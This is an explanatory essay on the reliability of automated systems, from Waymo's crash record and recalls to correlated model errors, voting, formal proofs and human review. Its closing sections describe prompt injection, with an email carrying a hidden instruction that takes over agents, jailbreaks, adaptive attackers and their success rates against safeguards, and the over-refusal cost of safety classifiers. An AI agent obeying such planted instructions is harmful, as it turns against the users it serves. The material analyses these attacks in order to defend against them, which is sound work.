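The 82% reduction depends on the estimate of how often human drivers crash. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. For injury crashes, it also adds an estimate of unreported ones, about 32% of the total. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

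An independent study found a smaller reduction in a broader class of crashes. IIHS researchers reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

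The comparison may also be biased because driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Crashes with human drivers were more than twice as likely as driverless ones to injure someone, and the empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an inflated airbag are also down by 82%. This is a good reply because empty seats can't explain a drop in airbag crashes.

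Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to show a difference. It has nearly reached the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. The record is also weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on other kinds of road. Analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

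Tesla started a small robotaxi service in 2025, but outsiders can't make the same comparison for it. IIHS says Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can see other companies' crash reports but can't calculate their crash rates. Figures for Tesla owners who use the company's driver-assistance software wouldn't be a substitute. Those owners have to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the figures measure the driver and the software together.

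### Driving past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains how this happened.

The cars had long included a feature to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off. Neither part of the software was unreasonable by itself, but together they produced a new error.

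The first known case was on September 22. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had the fix by November 17. The cars hit nobody, but Waymo received 12 citations over seven weeks. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. A more useful denominator would be the number of stopped school buses the cars came across.

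Fleet size also affects how to interpret a single incident. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October after one car passed a school bus in Georgia, and reasoned that other such incidents were likely because the fleet drove so many miles. By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 such incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from an NHTSA official. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused and said its software fixes were sufficient.

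The fix may not have worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The lack of citations is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting one.

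### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with freeway construction. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

The problem came back within months. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In another incident, a Waymo drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, but California still banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips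 nationwide.

The November recall covered all 4,488 cars. Waymo had no software fix for the closed lanes at the time, so it kept the cars off freeways, which removes the error by giving up part of the job. A second recall on the same day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice.

These incidents don't affect the 82% figure because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on surface streets. It doesn't include a car that drives through a freeway construction zone without hitting anything.

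The repairs suggest a rare error isn't always hard to fix. The school-bus fault had an identifiable cause, and engineers had a fix for it within weeks, although later incidents suggest there were other causes too. Errors at freeway closures are probably harder to fix because the closures vary so much. Workers may block a lane with cones, signs, trucks or a police car, so a fix that works at one site may fail at the next.

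### Help from a remote agent

When a Waymo car's software can't identify something with confidence, it can send a question to a remote human agent. The agent gives information or advice, but the software keeps driving the car. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely.

The agent can also be wrong. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, two months after the school-bus fix. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

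Critics say that remote help hides how often the cars would fail by themselves. Karpathy told Patel that companies like Waymo had moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. As an invented example, suppose a car asks for help once every 1,000 miles and would crash in 1% of those cases without an answer. That would add ten crashes per million miles, about 15 times Waymo's present rate of injury crashes. If remote staff prevented all of them, none would appear in the crash data. Waymo would have to publish how often its cars ask for help and how often the answer prevents a mistake before anyone could do this calculation with real numbers.

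Waymo's defenders can reply that other people on the road care only about the combined result of the car and its remote assistance, just as airline passengers don't mind whether the pilot or the controller catches a wrong altitude. They are right about present safety. Waymo also says an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with the industry's best practices, but such an audit doesn't show the cars' own error rate.

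That rate still matters for judging whether the service can grow. If a power cut put out the traffic lights across a city, hundreds of cars might need help at once, and there might not be enough agents to respond. Remote help also doesn't prevent errors when the software assigns high confidence to the wrong action. In the original school-bus fault, the software calculated that the car should move.

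### How safe is safe enough

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in a 2017 RAND study that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. According to Waymo's summary, they compared releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release prevented more harm.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40,000 people a year die on the roads, and driverless cars could take over a quarter of the driving, which accounts for 10,000 of the deaths. Cars 10% safer than human drivers would save 1,000 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save 9,000. If the better cars arrive in five years whether or not the first ones are released now, releasing the first ones now saves an extra 5,000 lives.

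But early release could lead to a terrible crash that turns the public against the technology and delays the better cars. Each year of delay means 8,000 more deaths, so an eight-month delay would cancel the whole benefit. On the other hand, cars on the road encounter situations their developers never thought of, which could help the better cars arrive sooner. The case for early release therefore depends less on the first 10% than on whether early release speeds up or slows down later improvement.

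Others argue that "slightly better than average" is the wrong standard, and cite surveys in which people want driverless cars to be several times safer than human drivers. Dolgov accepts that a new technology "is held to a higher standard". The surveys asked about imaginary cars, and people may change their answers once they have ridden in real ones. But other reasons for a stricter standard don't depend on surveys.

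The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful, sober driver who switched to a car only slightly better than average could end up less safe. Waymo therefore also tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the road, though Dolgov wonders whether such a driver exists. But careful drivers would also benefit if machines replaced the dangerous drivers they share the road with.

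Cars that run the same software share its errors. A single release put the same fault in stopping for school buses into 3,067 cars, whereas one human driver's lapse doesn't spread to other drivers. A good record up to August 2025 did not rule that out. Shared software also makes repairs faster, since the fix reached every car within two weeks, sooner than anyone could have retrained 3,067 human drivers.

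Responsibility would also be concentrated. If one company's cars did half of all American driving at half the human death rate, about 10,000 people a year would die in crashes involving them. The company would have prevented about 10,000 other deaths, but any lawsuits would come from the families of the people who died.

Waymo's record on city streets has already made much of this dispute outdated. Its rate of injury crashes is between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate, and its rate of serious-injury crashes is about a nineteenth. It would therefore pass a test of "several times safer" for injuries, though not yet for deaths alone.

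California's regulator nevertheless took the cars off the freeways after incidents in which nobody was hurt. According to Rivers, the regulator called the repeated incursions into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers were present. Avoiding crashes at intersections doesn't make those workers safer. The FAA applies similar reasoning when it sets a separate limit for each way an aircraft can fail.

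## Catching the errors that remain

A second pilot confirms an altitude, a fact-checker phones a source, and Waymo's remote staff answer questions that the car's software can't. Checks like these can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. How well they work depends on how many errors each check misses and whether different checks miss the same ones.

### Two checks that each miss 5%

Suppose a reviewer reads the letters an AI system drafts and misses 5% of the errors. An auditor then reads the same letters and also misses 5%. If the errors the reviewer missed are no harder for the auditor to spot than the others, 0.25% of the errors (5% of 5%) get past both.

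But some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose the auditor always misses a fifth of the errors that the reviewer misses, because neither has heard about a recent change in the law. Those errors are 1% of the total. The auditor also misses 5% of the other 4%, so 1.2% get past both, nearly five times as many as before.

A third reader who also hasn't heard about the change would lower the figure only to about 1.01%. Telling the auditor about the new law would bring it back to 0.25%.

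In *Human error* (2000), James Reason, the psychologist whose definition of error was quoted earlier, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move as conditions change, and an error does harm only when holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from the slips and shortcuts of people doing the work. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor equipment, which result from earlier decisions and can go unnoticed for years.

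A latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. If a company cuts staff, the person drafting a letter and the person checking it may both have to hurry. Reason's picture doesn't show how often holes line up, so engineers have to measure it.

### Programs and models that fail together

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, described earlier, was an early attempt at such a measurement. Students at two American universities wrote the 27 programs for an imaginary missile-defence system, each working alone from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 130 of the million inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

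Language models probably have even more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared the mistakes of 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Even if each model had been wrong 80% of the time, independent errors would have produced only about three such questions.

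All 37 models chose the same wrong answer out of nine on one question, and 36 of them did so on six more. Flaws in the test caused some of this agreement.

More recent models also make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time.

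On 98.4% of the Colombian questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a user has no obvious way to tell which one. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from giving them reliable sources, not from consensus. That goes a little further than the evidence, because the vote it reports counted all models equally. Giving more weight to models with a good record might work better, although a company that knows which model has the best record could use that one alone.

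*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes were more common between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Accurate models may share mistakes partly because some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models tend to choose those. A company that uses one model to check another should therefore pick a checker from a different developer, though this may help less as models improve.

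### Voting on a million small steps

Voting can work very well when a model's mistakes are mostly random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Leading models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

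Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a small, cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a separate task. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and gave the next move and the resulting position. It repeated the task until one answer had come up three more times than any other, and the system accepted that answer.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The table shows this probability for p = 99.9%, which is roughly the model's accuracy.

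| Lead required | Error rate per move | Expected errors in 1,048,575 moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | 1,049 | Almost none |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 1 | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote before accepting an answer makes errors about a thousand times rarer and takes only about one more answer per move. No learning curve based on more training data improves nearly that fast. But if the model is right less than half the time, voting can make it less accurate. With a 40% chance of being right on each attempt, the right answer would be the first to reach a three-vote lead only 23% of the time.

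The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. In a preliminary test, the model answered 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and never got the same step wrong both times. In the full run, though, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

To reduce such shared errors, the system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with around one in 1,000 shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. But the main danger to a voting system is several votes being wrong on the same step, and discarding both kinds of answer reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were wrong.

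The system completed the puzzle without an error. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program could do the same, but they wanted to find out whether language models could carry out a very long task.

The puzzle suited their method unusually well. Under the given strategy, each move has exactly one right answer, so the system could count votes by matching identical answers. The researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the model's error rate beforehand and work out how large a lead the winning answer needed. They also supplied the strategy, so the model didn't have to find one.

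Voting is much less practical for larger pieces of work. Two correct programs are rarely identical, for example, so a system that counts matching answers might never find a winner. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps in each piece, and they leave open which real tasks people can break into small enough steps. The payment system could use voting to read the amount on an invoice, but voting would help less with an unusual contract, because a model that misunderstands it once will probably misunderstand it again.

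### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker such as Lean provides much stronger evidence than a vote because it rejects any proof with an invalid step. The checker is a small program that has itself been verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses of language models.

A proof checker can also check proofs that are too long for a human reader. Mathematicians needed months to verify the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked version of 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days. To trust the result, people need to read only the statement of the theorem and its definitions.

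For software, deciding what to prove is harder. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries, made with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which try to crash a program by feeding it huge numbers of varied inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs built from the libraries would finish normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

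No test could establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Formal verification used to take experts years, but this project took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

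The proofs still leave a lot open:

- They cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors, while most laptops and phones use other kinds.
- They assume a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.
- They don't cover programs that run several threads at once or load shared code while running, or hardware that misbehaves.
- A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

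Claude also failed to prove some of the programs it attempted.

In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python programming language, with a proof that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. Testing was still needed to find out how well that description matched Python itself. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and the standard version of Python gave the same results on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The other 850 or so were all known edge cases.

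Bugs can also lie in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes how the blogger at kirancodes.me had Claude test a compression program with a proof that, for any data under one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. The proof doesn't show that the files get smaller, since a program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy it. In 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the software that Lean programs need in order to run.

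In a more serious case, Symbolic Software reported five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries (*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, 2026). Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification and accused Symbolic Software of acting in bad faith.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and under what assumptions. They write for a company that sells verification and so have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but these cases support it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also very optimistic about formal verification, but doesn't trust a system much more just because someone calls it "formally verified". It is more useful to know which property someone proved. For the payment system, an engineer could prove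 that the software never pays the same invoice twice, but not that an invoice is genuine.

### Declining to answer

When an answer can't be checked, an AI system can still avoid some errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Current models differ greatly in how often they abstain. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The firm's October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

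Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". Its denominator is only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. The number of wrong answers also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. The table compares two invented models on 100 questions.

| | Knows more, guesses often | Knows less, rarely guesses |
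|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Guessing rate | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| No answer | 16 | 48 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 28% | 4% |

The model that rarely guesses makes far fewer errors, but it leaves almost half the questions unanswered. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

Suppose a wrong payment costs $1,000 and an employee can handle a payment correctly for $5. If the AI system assigns a 99% probability that a payment is right, the expected cost of an error is $10, so the system should pass the payment to the employee. It should pay only when the probability is above 99.5%. For a letter that an employee can also handle for $5, but where an error costs $50, the threshold would be 90%. In general, the threshold is 1 − (cost of passing on a case ÷ cost of an error).

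Sending a system's least confident decisions for review works only if its confidence is a good guide to its errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 payments are wrong and the system flags the 500 payments with the lowest confidence. Those 500 might include 150 of the errors if its confidence is informative, but would include only about ten if its confidence is unrelated to its errors.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every task an agent completed with every task it failed, and counting how often the agent was more confident about the one it completed. A score of 50% is no better than chance. Newer agents improved on only one of the two benchmarks described earlier, so a company should test abstention on its own cases before relying on it.

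### Asking a person to watch

Passing difficult cases to people works only if those people are ready for them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why they might not be. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to, and leave people to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But people lose skills they don't practise, and taking over in an emergency requires more skill than routine work.

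Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She thought it ironic that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

A study of doctors supports the point about skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop.

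People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. They gave up searching sooner when there were few tools to find.

Experts at work also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%.

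### When the system gets better

Wolfe's result implies that reducing an AI system's errors can make its human reviewer less effective. The volunteers missed 16% of the tools when one picture in ten contained one. The table applies their miss rates to a reviewer checking 10,000 cases. Reading a letter isn't the same as searching a picture, so the figures are only illustrative.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Share the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
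|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 30% | 30 |

The AI system improves tenfold, but the number of errors that get through falls only about fivefold. That number could even rise if the reviewer's attention dropped quickly enough. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1% while the reviewer went from missing 10% of errors to missing 30%, the number getting through would rise from 20 to 30 per 10,000 pieces of work.

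Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters. This was one experiment on one kind of work, so it doesn't show that better AI usually leads to worse results.

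How predictable a machine seems also affects how many of its failures people catch. For *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. Volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task, so they may have missed failures less because they trusted the machine than because they had other work to do.

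Experience helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

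### What helps reviewers

Telling reviewers to be careful is unlikely to be enough. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Short practice sessions during the search, with many targets and immediate feedback, did help people find more of the rare targets afterwards. But people also raised more false alarms, because the practice had made them more willing to report a target rather than better at distinguishing targets from other items.

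Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A company could mix known errors into the letters its reviewer reads, which would also reveal the reviewer's miss rate. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted errors, about 20% of the real ones are probably getting through, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had some volunteers either decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These volunteers still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than others who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A company that adopted such a design would probably have to stop staff from bypassing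 it.

AI can also direct reviewers' attention to where errors are most likely. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Radiologists still read every mammogram, so a low score from the AI could not by itself cause a cancer to go unseen.

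## When someone is looking for the failures

People who attack AI systems change their inputs until something works, whereas cancers don't change to evade a screening programme. A low average error rate gives little protection against attackers, because it describes the cases that normally come in. An attacker chooses the input, can try again after a failure and can keep using whatever succeeds.

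Suppose one oddly worded kind of invoice always fools the payment system, and only one honest invoice in a million is worded that way. A test on 30,000 ordinary invoices has a 3% chance of including one. A fraudster who knows about the flaw will use that wording every time.

### A hundred tries at 1%

If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%. The attacker therefore has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

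| Share of attempts stopped | Beaten within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | Almost certainly |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each nine that a developer adds to a system's reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, but someone looking for failures can cancel that out by making ten times as many tries. This puts the developer at a disadvantage, because a program can easily make the extra tries.

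Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows. But if the defence always fails in 1% of situations and never in the others, trying the same target again won't help.

Reusing a successful input matters more than either. At a 1% success rate, finding the first input that works takes 100 tries on average. If that input then works every time, the 1% rate applies only to finding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction, which an attacker can send to a thousand inboxes to take over every AI agent that obeys it.

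### Two misses in 2,447

An early experiment shows how much the two kinds of reliability can differ. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to get a failure rate close to zero on a harmless task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories, then scored how likely the new sentence was to describe a character being injured. A filter blocked every sentence that scored above about 0.2%. Any injury that got past the filter counted as a catastrophe.

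The final classifier was tested on 100,033 ordinary snippets and missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. It also blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. This had almost no downside, because the story model could generate another sentence, and human judges rated the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones. Roughly 74,000 snippets passed the filter, and more than 99.99% of those were safe.

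The researchers also paid people to look for failures in the first version of the classifier, who took 13 minutes on average to find one with a rewriting tool and 20 minutes without it. The researchers then added these failures to the training data, a method called adversarial training. After that, finding a failure took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without. This improvement did not appear in the test on ordinary snippets, where the first version had also missed only two injuries.

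The 26 minutes may understate how hard the finished filter was to beat. While collecting failures for training, contractors only had to get the score below 5%, which is much easier than getting it below 0.2%. The timed tests probably used the same 5% target. But the contractors weren't the strongest possible attackers. The examples they found against the later classifiers tended to be borderline, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had died earlier. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers, they found examples with more blatant injuries.

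The classifier was tiny by today's standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but to leave the same basic problem.

### Instructions hidden in documents

Today's version of the problem is prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document, and an AI agent working for someone else reads it and carries it out. The payment system would be exposed to this because it reads invoices from strangers.

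The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan on a model from November 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. So the successes were concentrated on certain targets, and attackers failed against some others in all 100 attempts.

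Later models have done much better. For a 2026 benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts, as Anthropic reported in September.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
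| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, the strongest reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. The type of work also made a large difference. Fable 5.1's rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding tasks but 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen. The gap was larger for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that no attack on it succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts when it worked through a screen. Safeguards lowered that only to 57.1%.

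Such rates go out of date even if the model stays the same. In July, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers beat Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September, the published results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the figure was 4.8%.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only one attack route, using attacks the company already knew. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came through the chat and higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

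### Attackers that adapt

A fixed list of attacks can't show what happens when the attacker adjusts to the defence. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the scenarios it will later attack. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, with and without "probes", a safeguard that inspects what an agent has just read and flags anything resembling a planted instruction.

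| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios beaten at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Off | 9.3% | 31 of 40 |
| Earlier version | On | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | Off | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger version | On | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 57% to 12.8%, but the attacker succeeded in only two fewer scenarios. With 200 attempts, it was almost as likely to succeed at least once at the lower rate as at the higher one.

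Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test. Real attackers usually don't know exactly which system they will face, and each extra attempt makes it more likely that someone notices them. These are fair reasons not to treat 57% as the risk to an ordinary user. But the 0.3% from the fixed attacks isn't that risk either, because a determined attacker can prepare.

The best results come from agents that use a web browser. In May 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In September, Fable 5.1 faced 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attackers succeeded in 29 attempts without safeguards and in none with the full set. By the rule of three, no successes in 110 scenarios means that attackers could beat up to about 2.7% of similar ones. The attackers had also developed these attacks against an older model, so they had no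 chance to adapt them to the new safeguards.

The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 followed a similar result, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Its article notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. The Shade results fit OpenAI's caution better than they fit the headline.

### What safeguard classifiers cost

Developers also use classifiers to stop people from deliberately misusing a model, for example to plan a cyberattack. A classifier has to catch jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules, without blocking many of the harmless requests that make up nearly all of what it checks. It was acceptable for Redwood's filter to block a quarter of harmless sentences, but a chat assistant that blocked as many harmless requests would soon lose its users.

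*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system from Anthropic that withstood a varied set of jailbreaks, including previously unseen strategies. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. That is a small burden on each user. But if only one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and all the extra refusals were mistakes, the system would refuse 380 more harmless conversations for each dangerous one.

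Anthropic's newer classifiers often pass a suspicious request to an older model instead of refusing it, which makes a false alarm less annoying. In the company's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5 involved no such fallback, but Interconnects still found the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 raises fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch but more than Opus 5. It chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking.

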